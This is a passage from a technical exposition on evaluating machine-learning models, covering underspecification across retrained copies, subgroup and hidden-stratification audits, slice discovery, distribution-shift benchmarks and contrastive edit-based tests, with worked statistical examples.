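D'Amour and colleagues did test retrained models. They took a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs and fine-tuned it ten times, varying only the random starting weights of the fine-tuned layers. They then measured, for each Fitzpatrick type, how often each network's top-ranked diagnosis was correct. The test set held about 4,100 images. Accuracy varied more between the ten networks within some skin types than it did overall, particularly in types II and IV. The permutation test on skin-type labels gave these results:

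| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

These p-values concern the variation between the ten networks, not differences in accuracy between skin types. The 0.03 for type IV suggests that the seed matters more for type IV images than for the same number of randomly selected images.

Even on that reading, 0.03 is weak evidence. If the seed had no special effect on any skin type and the four tests were independent, at least one p-value would be 0.03 or lower 11% of the time. The usual correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, and with four comparisons that gives 0.0125. Type IV images may also be harder, and this shuffle does not correct for that. D'Amour and colleagues call the results exploratory and consider type V too small to characterise reliably.

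They also point out that on this test set some of the ten networks would appear to have larger disparities across skin types than others, although the same pipeline produced all ten. An auditor's verdict could depend on which network the developer happened to submit. Ginjala and colleagues' results for accent groups are stronger evidence of this, since a larger test set hardly reduced the variation between seeds.

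### When equal performance is the wrong expectation

Some groups are harder to predict than others, even for a perfect learner. Suppose a model diagnoses a disease from scans, some clear and some ambiguous. The best possible accuracy is 95% on clear scans and 50% on ambiguous ones, which are equally compatible with disease and health. If younger patients have only clear scans and half of older patients' scans are ambiguous, the best possible accuracy is 95% for younger patients and 72.5% for older ones. More data will not close this gap, and a developer could equalise the scores only by making the model less accurate for younger patients.

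Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, a paper that D'Amour co-wrote, prove that such gaps are normal. They study several ways in which groups can differ, and in none of them does optimal prediction guarantee equal average performance. They recommend supplementing the plain comparison with a controlled one. The analyst picks a variable V that might explain the gap, such as the kind of scan, and reweights the whole population so that V has the same distribution as in group a. If m is the metric and M_a its average in the reweighted population, then

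T_a = (average of m in group a) − M_a.

In the example, reweighting the population until half its scans are ambiguous gives M_a = 72.5% for older patients, so T_a is zero and the kind of scan explains the whole gap. Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on American census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Controlling for the model's inputs explained much of the difference in performance when predicting whether someone earned over $50,000, but generally not when predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

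This correction can also hide a model's flaws. Suppose the "ambiguous" scans are readable, but the model never learned to read them because its training data contained few older patients. It would fail on such scans at any age, and T_a would again be zero. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot separate poor fit from unavoidable difficulty. Retraining can sometimes show that the difficulty was avoidable, if another predictor with the same held-out accuracy reads these scans reliably. If none of the retrained predictors can, the difficulty may still be avoidable, since they may all share the same gap in their training data.

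Label errors can also produce a false gap. If a fifth of the test labels in one stratum are wrong, a perfect predictor will score only 80% there. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". 92% of fractures were labelled abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease were. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues link the low score to both the poor labels and the disease's subtle appearance, but how much each contributed cannot be determined from the score alone.

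### The choice of metric

Two groups can be equal on one metric and far apart on another. Suppose a test correctly identifies 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people in each of two groups, so its accuracy is 90% in both. If half of the first group is sick, 90% of its positive results are correct. If a tenth of the second group is sick, only 50% are, because the many healthy people in that group produce as many false positives as the few sick people produce true ones. A developer who compares only accuracy would miss this gap of 40 percentage points in the reliability of positive results.

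*Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute over which fairness criterion to apply to COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool met other criteria, including that a given score should imply the same chance of reoffending in every group.

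A group's AUC depends only on how a predictor ranks the cases within that group. If the predictor raises every score in one group by the same amount, that group's AUC stays the same, but more of its healthy members score above the threshold for a positive result. A developer who plans to use one threshold for everybody should also compare the groups' error rates at that threshold.

The developer should choose the metric before seeing the results, based on the harm that the contract is meant to prevent. Otherwise it is too easy to find a metric that makes the groups look equal or unequal.

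### Many groups, small groups and guessed groups

When there are more than a few groups, people usually summarise the comparison in one number, such as the difference between the best and worst group. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that such summaries exaggerate the true differences between groups. In one of their simulations, the model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 100 groups of 50 people. The standard error in each group is 5.7 points, so the best and worst groups typically appear about 28 points apart.

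For the variance between groups they give an exact correction. If σ_k is the standard error in group k, and there are K groups, then on average

observed variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σ_k²,

so the analyst subtracts the last term. Jordan's estimate for retrained networks works in the same way, with predictors in place of groups. An analyst who uses resampling to put an interval around the result has to subtract about twice as much, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. Lum and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts income from 1994 census records, where the smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals indicated a definite disparity between groups in the share of high earners that the model identified. The corrected intervals included zero.

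Dropping the small groups from the audit would avoid the noise, but it would also exclude the people who may need the audit most. Collecting more cases from those groups is better where possible, as Buolamwini and Gebru did by choosing their six parliaments.

Often the attribute was never recorded, so analysts estimate it from other data. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) reports that BISG, a method that infers race and ethnicity from surnames and addresses, has an AUC above 0.9 for most groups but only 0.61 and 0.77 for the two smallest. Wrong estimates can hide a real gap between groups. If half of the cases assigned to the rare group in the earlier example came from the common group, predictor Q would appear to be right on about 84% of the rare group instead of 70%.

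Someone also has to choose the groups. Lopez-Paz and colleagues want people to ask of every fairness claim, "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" They propose that affected people, journalists and outside experts assemble their own test sets, some of them hidden from the developer. Public rankings of language models usually rest on aggregate scores, and *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly argues that users should be able to define and compare the slices that matter to them.

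### Strata that nobody labelled

Sometimes an important subgroup of a test set is unlabelled. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*, and their main example is a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already receiving treatment. The network did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

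That review of errors is one of three methods that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare. Another is to list the important subclasses in advance and label them all. This showed that a hip-fracture network that detected 98.1% of fractures overall detected only 90.0% of subtle ones, but it cannot reveal a subclass that the experts leave off the list. The third is to use an algorithm to group the test images by the network's internal features, then look for groups with many errors. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. On the limb X-rays, the method barely separated the known subclasses.

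Researchers have since developed this third approach under the name *slice discovery*. *Domino* (2022) defines a slice as a set of cases that share a concept an expert would recognise. A model underperforms on a slice if its average score there is lower than elsewhere by more than a chosen margin ε. Most methods search for clusters of similar cases with high error, and a person then examines and describes each cluster.

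Those descriptions are often wrong. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer-science students clusters of photographs in which a network had often failed to detect an object. The students wrote down where they thought the network underperformed, and the researchers tested each hypothesis on a new sample of photographs that matched it. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below the average for that object. Of the 136 hypotheses they could check, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for clusters from Domino, 49% for clusters from another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random collections was statistically significant.

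Clusters that looked coherent were no more likely than others to lead to a correct hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms select the errors within a group and leave out the successes. Suppose a network misses 20% of stop signs in every kind of weather. An algorithm could still group the missed signs that stood in snow, and the person looking at them would conclude that snow is the problem. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats discovered slices as a source of hypotheses, to be checked on every case that fits the description. *GH-ESD* (2025) builds a check into the search. A language model helps propose descriptions of possible failures, and a statistical analysis of the errors tests them.

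Checking requires labels for the new stratum, which can be expensive. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of labels needed by having an algorithm choose which cases a person should label. They tested this on toxic-comment classifiers, which may do badly on comments about a particular demographic group. For several such strata, their best methods reached competitive accuracy with labels for only 2–10% of the available cases.

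The search can also miss a stratum. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine acquired an image. If the network's internal features no longer encode such a difference, clustering them will not recover it, even if the difference degrades performance.

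Slice discovery also normally starts from the errors of one predictor, and an equally accurate predictor may fail on different cases. A developer should therefore run the search on several retrained predictors, label every member of each suspected stratum in fresh test data, and score all the predictors on all the strata.

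## Shifted evaluation: testing on a different distribution

A stratified evaluation can only compare cases that the test set already contains. If all the eye photographs in it came from four types of camera, no way of dividing them up will show how a predictor handles a fifth. A shifted evaluation adds the missing cases. The developer names a way in which the data might change, specifies a distribution P′ that differs from the training distribution P in that way, draws labelled test cases from P′ and measures average performance on them. For a classifier f,

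shifted accuracy = Pr( f(x) = y ), where (x, y) comes from P′.

The contract is that average performance will survive the named change. A pass covers that change and no other.

### Ways to build the shifted distribution

The easiest method is to transform existing inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* then defines P′ as the distribution of (T(x), y), where T is the transformation and (x, y) is an ordinary case. ImageNet-C, for example, consists of ImageNet validation images with synthetic corruptions, such as pixelation or simulated snow, added at several intensities. The labels and the mix of classes stay the same, so any fall in the score comes from the corruption. This tests whether the predictor is invariant to T, provided that people can still recognise what the transformed images show.

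Collecting new data by a different protocol changes more things at once. ObjectNet, a crowdsourced collection, shares 113 classes with ImageNet but deliberately varies the objects' settings and positions. It tests whether a predictor's accuracy depended on patterns in the original collection, such as chairs appearing upright, but a low score does not show which pattern was responsible. ImageNet-V2, by contrast, repeats ImageNet's collection process as closely as possible, and even the small differences that remain lower accuracy.

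A developer who knows where the predictor will be used can test it on data from a matching instrument or population, such as images from a clinic's own camera or tissue slides from another hospital. These tests come closest to deployment, but they can combine the effects of several changes, since hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment.

If the developer already suspects a shortcut, the most direct test uses cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For the bit strings of D1, a developer who suspects bit 5 would use the eight strings in which bits 2 and 3 agree and bit 5 differs from them. If Rule 2 is correct, Rule 5 scores 0% on these strings. Rule 3 still scores 100%, because the developer did not suspect bit 3 and so included no strings in which it differs from bit 2.

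Averaging can also hide a difference between predictors. Suppose P′ mixes those eight strings equally with the eight in which only bit 3 differs. Rules 3 and 5 now both score 50%, although they disagree on every string. Recording how often pairs of predictors disagree, as well as each one's accuracy, would reveal this difference.

### Corrupted and unusual photographs

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet from scratch. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of Big Transfer (BiT), a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The corruptions below are at their highest intensity. Each cell gives the mean accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

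| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

A standard deviation of 2.4 points typically puts the best and worst of 50 networks about 11 points apart. Sampling noise cannot explain this spread under pixelation, because it contributes a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points on a test of 50,000 images. ImageNet accuracy would not help a developer pick the best network, since every 95% interval for its correlation with an ImageNet-C score included zero.

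A harder corruption does not always produce a wider spread between copies. Contrast lowered ResNet-50's accuracy more than pixelation did, but left the copies much closer together. For BiT, contrast produced the widest spread. A developer therefore cannot assume that a corruption that separates the copies of one architecture will separate those of another.

On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 copies had similar accuracies but often gave different answers. Two copies disagreed on 51% of the images, against 16% on ImageNet. Part of this gap comes from ObjectNet's choice of classes, since the copies disagreed on 24.5% of ImageNet photographs from the 113 classes the two datasets share. Much of the rest probably follows from lower accuracy. Jordan cites earlier findings that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each is wrong, and the ratio of disagreement to error is almost the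 same on both tests, 0.66 on ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet. The 51% shows how much an individual answer depends on the seed, but it is weak evidence that some copies are better than others at unusual photographs. D'Amour and colleagues' permutation test and Jordan's noise-corrected variances are better evidence for that.

### A new camera and a new population

The ten retinal networks detect eye disease caused by diabetes. They are intended for use in places that include areas with few doctors, where clinics may have types of camera that weren't in the training data. The networks' AUCs varied more on the 287 images from an unseen camera type than on the standard test, but the small number of images could account for much of that difference.

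A comparison of two of the ten networks is more informative. D'Amour and colleagues plotted each network's *calibration*, or how closely its predicted risk matches the actual frequency of disease. The two curves were almost identical for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one. Both networks judged the same 287 images, so an unusual sample of eyes would have affected both. However, this is only one of 45 possible pairs, and each point on a curve is based on a fraction of the 287 images.

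The genetic example has the same structure as D1. A *polygenic risk score* is usually a linear model that predicts a trait from many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant that affects the trait may be almost interchangeable in the data with several that do not. A common solution is to group the variants into clusters and keep one representative of each. D'Amour and colleagues used UK Biobank data to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with different representatives. All 1,000 predicted about equally well for the British population they were trained on.

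Errors varied much more on participants whom the study classed as "non-British", as expected if the correlations between neighbouring variants differ between populations, because a stand-in for the causal variant then stops working. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.20), which is distinguishable from zero but almost useless for choosing a score. The standard method for picking representatives was slightly better than random choice on the British test set and no better on the other. The experiment varied a preprocessing choice and used no neural network or training seed, so underspecification is not limited to deep learning.

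### Sentences that defeat a shortcut

The widest spreads come from language tasks. In *natural language inference*, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a large dataset for this task, the first sentence often implies the second when they share most of their words, so a model can score well by checking for shared words. HANS is a test set in which that shortcut and two related ones often fail. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same.

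McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On the HANS examples that swap subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%; guessing would give 50%.

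The copies performed fairly consistently on five of the six main HANS categories. On the sixth, where the sentences share all their words but the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. If the categories are equally large, a 50-point difference in one changes the overall HANS score by only about eight points. A shifted test set can therefore need stratifying, as a held-out one does.

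*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 copies, one that uses sentence structure and one that treats a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words, so lucky guesses on particular sentences do not explain the differences between copies. The paper also cites earlier work that found the two groups in separate basins of the training loss, which are regions of good weights with worse weights between them.

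D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their 100 fine-tuned copies of the larger BERT model. They added tests by Naik and colleagues that modify ordinary sentence pairs, for example by introducing spelling mistakes or appending "and true is true". Accuracy again varied far more on most of these tests than on MNLI. The rank correlation between test accuracy and MNLI accuracy was 0.07 for HANS and between −0.07 and 0.17 for most of the other tests, but 0.40 and 0.43 for the two versions of the spelling test. A sentence with a spelling mistake is still much like an ordinary MNLI sentence, which may be why MNLI accuracy predicts accuracy better there.

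### Telling a shared drop from a spread

Testing several equivalent predictors shows how far their average falls below the held-out score and how widely individual predictors scatter around that average. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 score by about 56 points, while changing the seed moved individual copies only a few points either way, so most of the drop was common to all 50. On the subject–object swaps, by contrast, BERT models ranged from complete failure to better than chance, depending on the seed.

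A drop that all the predictors share suggests a structural failure, but the shifted cases may be inherently harder, for instance because heavy pixelation removes detail. The developer can check this by asking people to label the cases or by training a predictor on data from P′. BiT's 55.5% on pixelated images shows that they contain much more usable information than the ResNet-50 copies extracted.

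All of a pipeline's models can also lose accuracy on the shifted data because the pipeline never returns the predictors that are equally accurate on the original distribution but would handle the shift. A wider search, such as the one in *Predicting is not Understanding*, might find them.

A pipeline can be underspecified even when the models it produces perform similarly under one shift. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network with a random, untrained first layer and a fitted second layer. When the network and the dataset are very large, copies with different first layers have nearly identical held-out error. Yet for any chosen copy, adding the same small change to every input can roughly triple its error while hardly affecting the others. A test set built from one network's failures is therefore biased against that network and makes equally accurate networks look more robust than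 they are.

### Does held-out accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

If better held-out accuracy reliably brought better shifted accuracy, developers could mostly concentrate on the ordinary test. The best evidence that it often does is *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), in which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its held-out accuracy. On many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line. R², the share of variance the line explained, was 0.997 for 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10 and a close reproduction of it, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Longer training, more data or a different architecture moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

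The line is straight only after a *probit* transformation, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why it appears. Inputs from two classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and adds βΔ to the mean, where Δ is a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen independently of Δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

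| Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) | ≤ (β/γσ) √( 2 log(2/δ) / d ).

When d is large, the right-hand side is close to zero, because a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction the classifier relies on. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 90% held-out accuracy would get about 81.5% after the shift, and one with 95% would get about 87.5%. The result assumes that Δ is independent of the classifier, so it doesn't apply to the shift D'Amour and colleagues used, which they chose to exploit one network's weakness.

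*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) finds the same linear pattern in how often pairs of models agree. This can be used to predict accuracy on the shifted data without labels for it, but only where the linear pattern holds.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The most striking was Camelyon17, a dataset of breast-cancer tissue slides from several hospitals. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The variation remained when the researchers averaged the results for each type of model over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which trains models on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

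Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, went further and looked for cases where higher held-out accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy. They read the shape of such plots as a diagnosis:

- **Rising line:** the shift is mild, and improving the held-out score helps on both tests.
- **Vertical line:** models with equal held-out scores differ on the shifted test, which is underspecification.
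- **Low horizontal line:** the shift is so severe that no model copes.
- **Falling line:** the best held-out score requires features that hurt under the shift, which is a structural failure.

On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training raised held-out accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes, this inverse pattern disappeared, because held-out accuracy was nearly constant while accuracy at the new hospital varied. They argue that earlier studies missed inverse patterns because of this sort of selection. In ordinary training, though, the held-out scores covered a very narrow range, and the trend became obvious only once they added models trained to differ from one another.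 Four of their five other datasets showed inverse correlations to some extent without such models.

In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify one possible cause, noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features, which can be enough to make the correlation negative.

### How a trend can coexist with scatter

A strong trend across architectures and wide scatter among equals are compatible, because R² compares the scatter with the whole range of models in the plot. Suppose the line accounts for a standard deviation of 15 points in shifted accuracy across many architectures, and the seed adds 2.4 points around it. Then

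R² = 1 − 2.4² / (15² + 2.4²) ≈ 0.975.

On the plot this looks like a nearly perfect line. But the line predicts the same shifted score for all models with the same held-out accuracy, so any difference between those models is scatter. For example, BiT is better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on every shifted test in the table, but among copies of either model, ImageNet scores poorly predicted scores on corrupted images.

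Held-out accuracy is therefore useful for choosing between a weak architecture and a strong one under many common shifts, but much less useful for choosing among retrained copies, which is the choice underspecification concerns. This reconciliation does not cover Camelyon17, where the results were too scattered to show a precise trend.

### Are the benchmarks testing the right shifts?

Recent work questions whether popular shift benchmarks can detect shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them and camels by the sand. Photographs of cows in an unfamiliar pasture would be a new distribution, but the model could still identify the cows by the grass. Only a test that breaks the link between animal and background, such as photographs of cows on sand, would expose the shortcut.

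In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) work out when a shift can reveal reliance on shortcuts. In those cases, held-out and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. They found such a correlation in most of the leading benchmarks they examined, and concluded that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing methods meant to remove shortcuts. They recommend looking for natural events that change the usual associations, such as a pandemic.

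This criticism applies to one use of a benchmark. A hospital that wants to know how well a predictor will work at a neighbouring site needs a representative sample from that site, whether or not the results fall on a line. If it discarded every test with a positive trend, it would favour the most damaging shifts and overestimate how often shortcuts cause harm.

A positive trend may also hide groups of cases with the opposite trend. Suppose model B has better held-out accuracy than model A. On 77% of the shifted cases, A scores 70% and B scores 68%. On the remaining 23%, A scores 50% and B scores 90%. B scores higher overall, 73% to 65%, despite scoring lower on the group that contains most of the cases.

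Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups with an algorithm that picks the shifted cases on which the correlation across models is as negative as possible. For chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 on all 71,433 images and −0.60 on 55,000 that the algorithm selected. On PACS, where models recognise objects in sketches, the algorithm found a clearly negative correlation only in a subset of about 6% of the images.

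An algorithm that may discard a quarter of the images is likely to find some pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one, so general difficulty does not explain the pattern. These checks show that the pattern holds for new models, but not that a doctor could identify the affected patients in advance. One category of lung-lining abnormality was only slightly more common in the selected X-rays (68%) than in the full set (61%).

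Other criticisms concern how researchers use shift benchmarks. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that when the DomainBed project tested 14 training methods under the same rules, most of the gains reported earlier turned out to come from inconsistent evaluation. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn that the usual protocol may leak information about the test data. In question answering, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, compared scores on shifted data with documented failures of existing models, and dispute the common assumption that the scores capture such failures. A developer who suspects a specific shortcut should therefore test for it directly rather than rely on a general shift benchmark.

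### Current models and unknown training data

The absolute scores in the older studies are out of date. ResNet-50 and BERT are small by current standards, and their failures on blurred photographs or simple passive sentences are weak evidence of what a leading model can do in 2026. In 2020, BiT was already five times as accurate as ResNet-50 on images with altered contrast. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that standard shift benchmarks are no longer hard enough for large models, because CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions, does very well on them without task-specific training.

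The spread between equivalent predictors has not disappeared in the same way. BiT's copies varied less than ResNet-50's under pixelation but more under contrast changes and on ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that, as models grow, underspecification may account for a larger share of the improvement still possible on shifted data. In 2026, Ginjala and colleagues still found a wide spread between seeds in speech recognition. Comparable evidence for the largest language models is scarce because retraining them is expensive.

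Average performance also drops in systems built on recent language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studies classifiers that detect malicious prompts and finds an 8.4-point gap for a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B when the test prompts come from a dataset left out of training. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

Pretraining makes it harder to say what counts as a shift. A network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on wildlife photographs has two training distributions. Miller and colleagues define "in-distribution" by the fine-tuning data alone, and acknowledge that pretraining changes the meaning of the term. In their plots, pretrained models stayed on the usual line for satellite images but followed a different one for photographs from wildlife cameras. One possible reason is that ImageNet shows objects from many angles,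 which may help with a camera in a new position but not with pictures taken from directly overhead.

If a language model's developer does not disclose the training data, P is unknown, and an outside tester cannot establish that P′ differs from it. The model may have trained on the supposedly unfamiliar test cases or close copies of them. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* considers this a possible reason for CLIP's high scores. A high score could therefore reflect robustness or familiarity, but a low score shows that the model breaks the contract, whatever it saw in training.

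A tester can reduce the problem by writing new cases after the model's training ends, or by transforming inputs in ways that are unlikely to appear online. If neither is possible, the tester can still compare two documented test sets and report the difference, without claiming that either matches the training distribution.

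## Contrastive evaluation: editing the input and watching the output

A contrastive evaluation compares the output for each edited test case with the output for its original. Its contract specifies how the output should respond to the edit. In D1, for example, changing bit 5 should never change the label. A shifted evaluation gives one average for the whole dataset, so scoring the edited cases that way shows how many answers are right after the edit, but not which answers changed.

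### Matched sets and their metrics

The unit of comparison is the *matched set*, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* defines as one input x_i put through a list of transformations:

z_i = ( T₁(x_i), T₂(x_i), …, T_k(x_i) ).

One of the transformations usually leaves the input unchanged. The tester runs the predictor on every member of the set, calculates a metric for that set, and summarises the results over all sets.

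The simplest metric is the *flip rate*, the share of matched sets in which the predicted label changes. For N sets with one edit each,

flip rate = (1/N) Σ 1[ f(T(x_i)) ≠ f(x_i) ],

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A set with several edited copies counts as flipped if any copy gets a different label, so flip rates are comparable only between tests with the same number of copies. Ten edits that each flip 2% of cases independently will produce at least one flip in 18% of sets.

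The flip rate misses changes that stay on one side of the decision threshold. If a hospital raises an alert at a predicted risk of 20%, an edit that lowers a patient's risk from 40% to 21% causes no flip. The *score difference*, s(T(x)) − s(x), is −19 points. Its average over all sets shows whether the edit pushes scores in one direction, and the average of its absolute value shows how far scores move regardless of direction. An edit that raises half the scores by ten points and lowers the other half by ten has a signed average of zero and an absolute average of ten.

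When the scores for a set of edited inputs should follow a known order, the tester can count how many sets break it. For example, a tester could raise the creatinine value in a patient's record in three steps and check that the predicted risk never falls, since creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

None of these calculations uses the correct answer, so a tester who is confident about how the output should respond to an edit can use unlabelled cases, whereas an accuracy score on shifted data needs labels. A language model that samples its answers may answer the same question differently on two runs, so the tester also needs to repeat the unedited input to measure how often the answer changes without an edit.

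### Edits that should and should not change the answer

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, introduced CheckList, which tests language systems with two kinds of edit. An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing the city in a complaint about an airline, and checks that the output stays the same. Theorists call the general property counterfactual invariance. A directional test makes a change that should affect the output in a known direction. For example, adding an insult to the complaint should not make a classifier rate it as more positive.

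Other edits should change the label. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Artzi and colleagues ask the people who built a dataset to alter its test cases by hand, in small ways that usually change the correct answer. An original case and its altered versions form a *contrast set*. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten language datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original test sets. They also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every case right.

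D1 shows why a developer needs both label-preserving and label-changing edits. Suppose again that Rule 2 is correct, and that the comparison also includes a useless predictor that labels every input POS.

| Edit | Required response | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 5 | Always POS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change bit 5 | Same label | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Change bit 2 | Different label | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

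The useless predictor passes every invariance test because its output never changes. The edit to bit 2 exposes both it and Rule 3, even if nobody suspected that a predictor might use bit 3. A developer has to guess the shortcut to write an invariance test, whereas writing a label-changing test requires knowing which feature should matter. Failing a label-changing test shows only that the predictor ignores that feature, not what it uses instead.

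The choice of starting inputs matters too. A predictor that takes a majority vote of bits 2, 3 and 5 also fits D1 perfectly. Changing bit 2 turns 01101 into 00101, and the vote still gives POS because bits 3 and 5 are both 1. Changing bit 2 in 01100 turns the vote from POS to NEG, as it should. A tester who used only strings in which bits 3 and 5 differ, such as 01100, would miss the fault.

### What averaging hides

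Suppose a two-label classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and an edit that preserves the correct label changes 50 answers from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 850 | 50 |
| Wrong before the edit | 50 | 50 |

Accuracy is 90% before and after, so a shifted evaluation on the edited cases would find no effect. But 100 predictions have flipped, which is a flip rate of 10%. If b answers go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right among n cases, then

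change in accuracy = (c − b)/n,  flip rate = (b + c)/n.

With more than two labels, a change from one wrong answer to another also adds to the flip rate but does not affect accuracy.

The bound that Marx and colleagues proved for two models also applies to one model before and after a label-preserving edit, so the flip rate cannot exceed the sum of its error rates on the original and edited inputs. The limit is 20% here, 2% for a classifier that is 99% accurate on both versions, and 60% for one that is 70% accurate on both.

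Whether the hidden flips matter depends on the use. A hospital that only wants to forecast how many patients will need dialysis next month may not care about them if the errors cancel. But if the model issues alerts for individual patients, a flip can mean that someone gets no alert because of the hour at which a nurse drew blood.

Pairing also makes the estimated change in accuracy more precise. In the example, the estimate has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.3 points if it came from two separate samples of 1,000 cases, because those samples would also differ in difficulty. If only 20 predictions had flipped, the paired standard error would be under half a point.

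### Gender and occupation in 100 BERT models

D'Amour and colleagues used matched sets to test whether equally accurate language models rely equally on gender stereotypes. They fine-tuned each of their five pretrained BERT models 20 times to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. All 100 fine-tuned models produced scores that correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90.

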